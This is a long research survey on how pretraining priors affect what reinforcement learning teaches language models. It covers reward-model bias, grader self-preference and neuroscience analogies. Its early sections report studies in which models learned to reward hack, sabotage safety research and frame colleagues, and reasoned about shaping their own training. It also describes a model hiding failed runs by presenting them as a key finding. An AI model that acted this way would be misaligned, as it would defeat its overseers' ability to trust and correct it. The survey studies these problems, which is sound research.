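Turner took the result as support for the view that training strengthens the thinking behind an act as well as the act. Commenters objected that it shows only that a model trained on a line of written reasoning will write more of it, which is little evidence about the hidden computation behind an answer. Several asked for a run trained on the programs alone, and the post's main author agreed that it would be valuable. If cheating still rose without the reasoning, the written intentions could not be the whole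 cause.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with good behaviour. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical, which cut its rate of misbehaviour in related tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, worked equally well.

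These experiments used imitation, and reinforcement learning could work differently. The reward applies to the whole rollout, so a model that considers cheating and then answers honestly can become more likely to do both. But if considering cheating doesn't change the chance of reward, the reward itself won't consistently make it more or less common. The danger is greatest when suspicious reasoning happens to accompany success, for instance because a model that thinks about the tests also reads the problem more carefully.

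### Giving a model permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* changes the apparent reason for a bad act during training. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the act or declares it acceptable, then removes the instruction after training. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting*, the training answers are always in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the prompt is removed. The suggested explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

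Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2025. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the team trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. When the researchers stated in the system prompt that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

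Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told the model about tricks such as ending the program before the tests run. Cheating rose to nearly 100% of attempts within 24 training steps. The five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, which included a test of whether the model would frame a colleague to gain influence. Runs with inoculation scored close to models that never learned to cheat.

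The same behaviour earned reward in both cases, yet the models differed in what else they learned. Pretraining plausibly explains the difference. In human writing, people who cheat without permission are often untrustworthy in other ways, while people who exploit a loophole on request are not. In Geodesic's terms, the instruction raises the probability that a rewarded cheat comes from a relatively harmless motive, and reward then strengthens that motive. The experiments are strong evidence that the context of a rewarded act affects what a model generalises from it, though they do not show that the network contains separate motives.

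Jose and Stastny also tested whether permission to reward hack could be given before reinforcement learning. They trained the model on 56,000 synthetic documents, about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more leniently. But after reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Part of the increase came from the documents, which had already worsened behaviour on one test before reinforcement learning, but the overall result held when the researchers excluded that test.

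A different set of documents, which claimed that reward hackers tend to judge right and wrong by consequences, did shape what the model learned later. Neither the documents nor training to cheat had much effect by itself on the model's ethical answers, but together they made it argue from consequences much more often. The documents had led the model to associate cheating with this kind of reasoning, but the association showed in its answers only after it learned to cheat through reward.

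Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones, such as the association between cheating and bad character. They used one model, one training environment and a small adapter, so heavier training on the documents might have had more effect. Young, a Geodesic researcher, summarises a result that fits their conclusion. Geodesic midtrained the 120-billion-weight model Nemotron on documents in which AI systems are misaligned only in a quarantine mode, marked by a newly invented token that had no older association to override. According to the summary, misalignment then generalised selectively.

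Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models fine-tuned with inoculation prompts could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a new prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when models trained on their own answers or on examples with reasoning, both of which are usual in reinforcement learning. However, Jose and Stastny note that a separate team found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it trained by reinforcement learning.

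Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when developers tried to repair a model afterwards. Models that had learned to write insecure code looked safe in ordinary tests after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of good conduct, but they misbehaved again when a prompt asked for the answer in the form of code. Results that suggest a motive has vanished, or that a good one has survived, may therefore not hold in situations the tests didn't cover.

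Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing for the possibility that a model's original motive does not survive and reward teaches the model to seek reward. Developers would try to make a harmless form of reward-seeking the most likely result, so that it displaces worse motives such as a long-term desire for power.

### Models that reason about their own training

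Geodesic's model treats motives as passive. They produce actions, and reward determines which motives grow. Two reports from late 2026 suggest this may not always hold. In October, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions in training would shape future models. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Anthropic's account of one episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned about how its answer might change training's effect on its honesty.

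Reasoning of this kind is an early form of the behavior in Turner's blueberry example, where an agent acts to protect its present aims from an update. It could preserve good aims as well as bad ones. To protect its motives successfully, a model would have to predict the effect of an update and act on that prediction often enough to matter, and occasional episodes do not show that it can. They do mean that a motive's survival may depend on the model's understanding of its training as well as on starting odds and rewards.

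### Giving different motives the same reward

A decisive experiment would start with copies of one base model and use midtraining and fine-tuning to give them different motives. One copy might try to help the user, another to satisfy the tests and a third to follow the letter of its instructions. The copies would need to be equally good at the training tasks. The researchers would also have to show that the copies behave differently in long agent tasks before reinforcement learning begins, because it is unclear from OpenAI's test whether its documents ever produced such a difference.

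All the copies would then train on the same coding and agent tasks for as long as a commercial model does. In one set of runs, every motive would earn the same reward. In others, a small, known share of tasks would reward satisfying the tests more than helping the user. The researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and train further copies with random rewards to measure how much any long training weakens a motive. At regular intervals, they would test all the copies in situations unlike any training task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested over 100 training sequences in more than 250 such environments, which suggests how broad the testing would need to be.

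If the copies still behaved differently after long training with equal rewards, the prior would have determined their motives. If they all came to behave alike, the cause would probably be a learning rule that favours one motive or a difference in the rewards that the researchers had missed. The runs with unequal rewards would show how well a motive survives when others earn more. In the three-action model, halving the difference in reward doubles the time a rare motive needs to take over. A similar relationship in real models would let developers estimate how long good initial motives will last.

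The experiment should also vary how common each motive is at the start, from half of all rollouts to one in a thousand. Geodesic suggests beginning with harmless traits that do not affect reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in written reasoning. Such a trait is easy to count, so researchers could first check whether its final frequency depends on its starting frequency, then try the same test with motives.

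Geodesic Research has announced plans for similar work. It plans to prepare large open models in different ways, mostly using a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights, and then put them through reinforcement learning on agent tasks like those in commercial training. Those runs could show whether the effects of good preparation last when the reward neither favors nor penalizes them. The team would also need tasks on which acting badly earns slightly more reward, to test whether the effects can last when training works against them.

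## What learned reward models inherit from pretraining

Tests of whether motives survive training usually treat the reward as external to the learner. This is reasonable when a program checks the answers, but a learned reward model has its own prior.

### From pairs of answers to a score

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, often after some fine-tuning, and replace its next-token output layer with one that gives a complete answer a single score. According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 analysis of why reward models help, developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint.

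The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or an AI system preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the rater chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's in proportion to 0.69, because the prediction was further off. When three quarters of raters prefer A, these changes balance at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1.

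The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

Preference comparisons also leave many of a reward model's scores undetermined. Skywork, a widely used preference dataset, has about 77,000 pairs. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the whole dataset carries less than 10 kilobytes. The vocabularies of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 language models share 85,517 tokens, so a single question has more possible one-token answers than Skywork has pairs. For nearly every answer, the score depends on how the network relates it to the few answers that raters compared, and the network learned most of those relations in pretraining. If raters preferred kind replies to curt ones, a network that represents "love" as similar to kindness may score that word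 highly, even though no rater judged it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that preference data only partly determines what a reward model learns. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of web text they read. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. On new comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest reward models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of sixteen summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since several summaries may be about equally good.

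### Freedom and love

Random seeds produce differences with no particular direction. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for consistent differences between model families in ten open-weight reward models from the public leaderboard RewardBench. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 series.

The researchers wrote 54 versions of a question that asks for the best or worst thing in one word, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored and ranked hundreds of words as answers, drawn from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers *agency*, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The other covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

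On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the question about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized, around 0.4 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families therefore favoured communion words at the top of the list, and the Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

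The results for moral themes are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both as answers to what the best thing is and as answers to what the worst thing is. A model that valued authority more should have ranked those words lower for the worst thing, so these scores may partly reflect a general liking for certain words. The difference between the models on care words did reverse between the two questions, as expected.

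The ten models differed in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion weights, and no Llama model had more than 8 billion. In an earlier analysis by the same group, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently reward models ranked tokens, so much of the variance could have other causes. But that analysis also included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

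### Tracing the difference back

If the base model is responsible for the difference, it should appear before reward model training. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also compared the language models as if one were the product of rewarding the other. Rearranging the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

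r = β log(π<sub>2</sub>/π<sub>1</sub>) + constant

Used directly, this reward gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would write. The researchers dropped β and weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 then scores 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44, whereas one that falls from a millionth to a trillionth scores almost zero. To test this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and it recovered all ten.

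"Freedom" was the highest-scoring token under the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. A formatting mark scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which had 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap generally grew with size. Larger models evidently do not converge on the same values just because they are more capable.

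This is good evidence that reward models inherit the difference, but it does not identify the cause within pretraining, because the two families differ in pretraining text, architecture and tokenization.

### How much preference data it took

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and Llama's rose for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through, with a gap still between them.

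The researchers used a second dataset, Unified Feedback, to vary the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap narrowed as they added pairs, and roughly 100,000 were needed to mostly close it. The choice of dataset had little effect.

That figure does not carry over to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one did, and its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and persisted after training on the largest Unified Feedback sample. Another group's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too. Christian and colleagues trained only small adapters, so updating every weight might have removed more of the gap.

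They expect these biases to affect the language models that developers train on the scores, though their experiments measured only the scores. The KL-penalised optimum gives a rough idea of what could happen when the policy and reward model come from the same family. Suppose the policy starts with odds of 2 to 1 for "Freedom" over "Love", and the reward model has inherited a score gap of 0.1 in the same direction. With β = 0.05, the odds end at 2 × exp(0.1/0.05), or about 15 to 1, because pretraining affects both the starting odds and the reward. A weaker penalty would keep the policy less close to its starting point and give the inherited score gap more influence.

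### Why averaging leaves shared errors

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make reward hacking harder. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this with groups of five. When one reward model scored an answer highest in a set, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Fine-tuning the same base model five times therefore adds little variety. When the largest reward models were used to select summaries, the selected summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs.

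Even the more varied groups shared errors. After reinforcement learning on averaged scores, summaries roughly doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong. About half of the helpful assistant's answers became lists.

Pretraining did not cause all of this. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, so the data gave the reward models some basis for favouring length, but they overweighted it. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so their frequency does not explain why several reward models came to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their five pretraining runs used the same architecture and body of text, which would make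 such agreement more likely.

Later theory explains what averaging can do. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), uses a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the variance to a fifth. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 0.6 of the original and a hundred to 0.505, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5.

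Disagreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. If every judge scores a flattering answer one point too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were really one point better, so a developer cannot tell from the scores alone which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that developers need an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

They also bound how far a search can exploit the error. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the average overstatement of its quality grows at most in proportion to √(log K), apart from any error that is the same for every answer. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises that limit by about 41%. The bound is harder to guarantee when training a policy, because earlier scores determine which answers the policy tries next. It holds only if the errors remain equally well behaved on the new answers,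 and Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation implies that they do not.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking, because a policy trained on a score close to the true reward also gains true reward. This is compatible with Afrin and Shihab's result if averaging brings the score closer to the true reward by removing errors that the judges do not share.

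Using judges from different model families does not guarantee enough variety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a Qwen model on the average judgment of itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve was smoother than with Qwen as the only judge, but training still collapsed late in the run. The four judges were not fully independent, because one was the model being trained.

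### When judging is easier than producing

Given these problems, developers might skip the reward model and train a policy directly on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy's own log-probabilities relative to the starting model's. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling new answers adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two methods reach the same optimum under idealised conditions, mainly that reward models and policies can represent the same set of scores.

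The two-stage version did better in experiments that used Pythia language models to summarise online posts. In that version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy then trained on the best and worst with the same DPO objective. Both versions used the same human preference data. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

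| Training | 1.4 billion weights | 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Then DPO on the original pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Then two passes of DPO on the original pairs | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Then DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Then DPO on the original pairs, followed by pairs ranked by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

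The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so training a model to judge summaries decently can take fewer comparisons than training one to write them. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that score well under some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

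If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which are easier to produce, and the reward model helped by about one percentage point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary. The reward model did not help at all in this test, where a model has to know the reference to judge a summary and can write the reference out if it knows it. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, as expected if judging is simpler than producing.

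The tests ruled out several other explanations, but they used small models and mostly one kind of task. The two-word version also switched the source of the preference data from people to GPT-4o. The result is still useful for understanding the prior, because the explanation relies on an inductive bias towards simple functions. That bias can also mislead, because "longer is better" is a very simple rule that matches many human choices. The summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments grew longer, as if the reward models had learned something close to that rule.

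### Language models as graders

Lambert calls the reward in preference training at best a proxy for what developers want. Verifiable rewards avoid part of the problem because a program that compares a number with the known answer has no pretraining from which to inherit a bias toward "Freedom" or "Love". A faulty test can still reward the wrong thing, but whoever wrote the test introduced that fault.

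Few tasks have a numerical answer, however. To reward a research report or a piece of advice, developers can ask a language model to grade it, sometimes with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that task. The grader may write a score, or the developer may use the probability it gives to the word "Yes". The grader needs no new output layer and sometimes no preference training. Without preference training, its judgments come entirely from the prompt and its earlier training. A rubric narrows the grader's choices, but the grader still determines whether an argument counts as "clear" or a source as "relevant".

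In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. An example from October suggests how this preference could affect grading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader built from the same model might well accept that finding.

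*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues.

The effect on reinforcement learning depends on what the grader favours. If it adds half a point to everything its own model writes, and all sixteen rollouts come from that model, the average also rises by half a point and every advantage stays the same. The bias affects training if some rollouts get a larger bonus than others. A grader that favours text to which it assigns high probability would give the largest bonus to the policy's most typical answers, so reward would strengthen habits that were already common. The bias would also matter when developers use the grader to choose between human and AI answers for training data. Epoch found a preference but not its cause, which could lie in pretraining,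 in later training or in how the models judge quality.

### Reward models outside public view

Christian and colleagues could test only open-weight models. The leading companies do not release the reward models behind their main systems, so outsiders do not know which base models these companies use, how many comparisons they train on or how much of the reward comes from language models acting as graders. A company with many millions of comparisons may have removed the biases found in small open models, but perhaps only on the subjects its raters covered. More comparisons of coding answers would not necessarily change how a model scores statements about freedom or family.

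The companies could find out with fairly little computing power. They could score a few hundred words on 54 prompts, and they could train two reward models from different bases on the same data and compare them on subjects the data left out. To learn whether any difference matters, they would then have to train the same starting policy on each reward model and see whether the resulting policies differ in the same direction.

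## What brains start with, and how far the comparison with language models goes

A reward model inherits tendencies from the text its network was pretrained on, and evolution partly sets an animal's rewards before birth. A newborn, for example, doesn't have to learn that pain is bad. Researchers disagree about how much else is innate in animals, and the answer affects which findings about brains apply to language models.

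An animal's prior depends on when the learning being studied begins. A newborn rat's prior comes almost entirely from its genome. An adult human trying a new video game also brings decades of experience.

### A learner with built-in rewards

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. The *Learning Subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum (a deeper region that helps select actions), the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, like the weights of an untrained network, and experience gradually makes its output useful. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It controls reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

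On this account, animals with similar learning systems come to behave differently because they receive different rewards. In a deliberately simplified example, Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's brainstem rewards high social status. Likewise, in the Reversi example, the same program becomes superb at winning or at losing depending on which one is rewarded.

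Adam Marblestone argues for the same division in the magazine Asterisk, and adds a reason why there must be many innate rewards. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but an animal could not learn from rewards for those alone, because it would probably die before receiving any. Evolution therefore supplied intermediate rewards for things such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Developers face the same difficulty when a task has twenty steps and is rewarded only if all of them are completed.

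The best anatomical evidence comes from recent atlases that classify mouse brain cells by their active genes. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, while the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have the most types of neuron. Different parts of the cortex contain largely the same types. As the number of neurons increases, the number of types also rises much faster in the steering regions than in the learning regions.

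Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what each part has to do. A general learner can grow by adding copies of one circuit, much as developers enlarge a network without changing its design. Innate reactions need separate circuits. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of head muscles to contract in sequence, timed to fit the animal's breathing.

The pattern fits Byrnes's account but doesn't establish it. Two regions with the same types of cell can still have different innate connections, so the number of types is weak evidence about whether the cortex starts out random. Many specialised brainstem circuits also have nothing to do with reward. Stimulation experiments link the steering regions to reward more closely. Chen and Macosko report that activating particular groups of cells in these regions in rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea. These are plausible components of an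 innate reward function.

### Connecting innate reactions to learned ideas

A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it, since the shape may be a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have connected the neurons that represent this shape in the visual cortex to the circuit for running away. The visual cortex learns its patterns during the animal's life, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent the shape, or whether any will. The mouse instead relies on the superior colliculus, an innate visual system in the brainstem. On this account, the brain needs two visual systems, one for fixed reactions and one for learning.

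Reactions to abstract ideas are harder to explain. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame seems to draw on innate machinery, even though no innate detector could recognise a scientist.

Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits called *Thought Assessors*, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Marblestone illustrates them with laughter. Babies innately laugh when tickled because tickling combines slight signs of danger with general safety. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and keeps its connections to those that help predict laughter. Later, a joke activates some of the same neurons, and the assessor predicts laughter again. The Steering Subsystem can respond to this prediction without representing jokes itself.

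A Thought Assessor works rather like a reward model. Both learn from outside judgments and rely on representations that a network already has. Their response to a new situation depends on which earlier situations the network represents as similar.

Marblestone says the details of this theory are far from validated, but some findings suggest brains have the parts it needs. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird memorised from a tutor. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so a reward can evidently depend on the situation as well as on a learned memory.

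The claim that a genome cannot point to learned concepts is strongest for individual neurons. A genome may still influence roughly where certain information ends up. In people and other primates, for instance, a particular area of cortex specialises in faces. An innate connection to that area could produce a crude reaction to faces even if experience determined what each neuron there represented.

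### Wiring that makes some things easy to learn

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Anthony Zador argues that genes specify much of an animal's behaviour and also prepare its brain to learn quickly. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice dig their own species' style of burrow even when raised by foster mothers of another species. When young rats first explore outside the nest, some cells in the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places. The tendency to form a map of places is innate, but each map depends on where the rat has been.

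Zador also calculates why a human genome cannot list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits or 0.75 gigabytes. A brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits, so a full list would take

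10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. A complete list is possible only for very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and listing the targets by the same method would take about 7 kilobytes.

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it must contain rules for building circuits. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can specify billions of connections in very little space. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may help, because it favours general rules that work for many tasks. The wiring of the visual cortex, for example, closely resembles that of the auditory cortex.

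The calculation is compatible with both Byrnes's account and Zador's. Byrnes agrees that the genome specifies the Learning Subsystem's architecture and learning rules. They differ mainly over where most of the useful innate information is. Byrnes locates it in rewards and reflexes, while Zador gives more weight to the initial wiring of the parts that learn. Many of Zador's examples, such as the mouse that flees a looming shape, fit either account, because the Steering Subsystem could produce those behaviors. Better evidence for Zador would be an animal that learns one association easily but fails to learn another under the same conditions.

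### Taste, light and sickness

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some rats ill with lithium or radiation and gave others an electric shock to the feet. In later tests that presented the taste separately from the light and noise, rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and shocked rats did the opposite.

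The reversal rules out two simple explanations. If taste were just easier to notice, the shocked rats should have avoided it too. If illness were just a stronger punishment, the sick rats should have avoided everything more.

The original experiment had a serious weakness, however. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that it had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of any new flavour for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and sounds, even if they had learned no link between cue and consequence. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but are short-lived.

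They then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each trained rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and immediately received either lithium or a shock. The next day it received the other, so all the trained rats had been both ill and shocked. Four days later, rats almost completely avoided a taste that had preceded illness or a light that had preceded shock. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations.

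Adult rats might have learned from past meals that illness tends to follow food. To test this, Domjan and Gemberling trained one-day-old pups, which had had little time to learn such a pattern. Pups of that age can't see or hear, so the researchers used the feel of cardboard instead of light and noise. Illness still made the pups avoid saccharin and not cardboard, and shock did the reverse. By Domjan's count, fewer than a dozen papers have tested all four combinations, but these controls make the result convincing.

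Psychologists call this readiness to learn some associations more easily than others *prepared learning*. It is the clearest support here for Zador's account, and an example of inductive bias in an animal. Byrnes's account is consistent with it if illness and shock send separate training signals to different parts of the Learning Subsystem, but evolution would still have had to set up those routes.

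The result is hard to reconcile with a simpler model in which the brain applies one reward to everything that came before it. A basic policy gradient does apply one advantage to all the tokens in a rollout. Language models also have biases, such as GPT-2's tendency to rely on easily extracted features in Cruz and colleagues' experiment. But a model cannot tell from a single number whether its mistake was more like bad food or a painful floor.

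### A disgusting cue that became attractive overnight

An innate reward can also change how an animal responds to a cue it has already learned about. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge trained rats with a metal lever that came out of a wall while a sound played. Each time, the rat then got a squirt of water in its mouth that was three times as salty as seawater. The rats soon learned to turn away when the lever appeared. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

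After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without salt water, and the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it on its first appearance that day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

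A learner that relies only on past rewards would not have done this. A simple rule for learning the value V of a cue is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward that follows the cue and α is the learning rate. If each squirt of salt has a reward of −1 and α is 0.1, then V starts at 0 and is about −0.995 after 50 squirts. The injection gives the rule no new reward to learn from, so V should still be −0.995 when the lever next appears. The rat would have to taste salt in its new state before the lever became attractive.

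The value of salt itself depends on the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that a salty taste normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but in sodium-depleted rats the same taste produced higher peaks than sugar had. That explains why salt becomes rewarding, but the rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment reacted to the lever before they had tasted any salt while depleted.

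In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes suggests that the rats' Learning Subsystem had learned to predict salt from the lever and kept making the same prediction, but the Steering Subsystem responded to it differently because of an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. Alternatively, the rats might have been able to imagine a future event and look up its true reward, as AlphaZero can use the rules of chess to score a finished game it has only simulated. Byrnes finds this implausible in an earlier essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, because the brain's reward depends on too many bodily signals to be calculated for imagined events.

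Rats don't always adjust so easily. Byrnes describes an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. The researchers later tested them when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

Byrnes attributes the difference partly to delay. In the salt experiment, the lever appeared for eight seconds, and the squirt came as soon as it withdrew. The thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. If specific predictions such as "salty taste" fade quickly with time and distance, the Steering Subsystem would receive one in the salt experiment but not in the experiment with thirsty rats. Byrnes devised this explanation after both results were known, but it fits a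 later experiment in which previous experience mattered slightly for nearly immediate outcomes and more for distant ones.

The salt result is good evidence for an innate reward that changes with the body's state and can act on a learned cue, as Byrnes's account requires. It doesn't count against Zador, who also expects the genome to contain such rules. The rats' behaviour alone cannot show whether the rule is in the hypothalamus, the brainstem or somewhere else.

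### Video games without familiar objects

For adults starting a new task, the prior is mostly a mixture of innate structure and earlier learning. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this prior helps. They built a simple game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing its rules or solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

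| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
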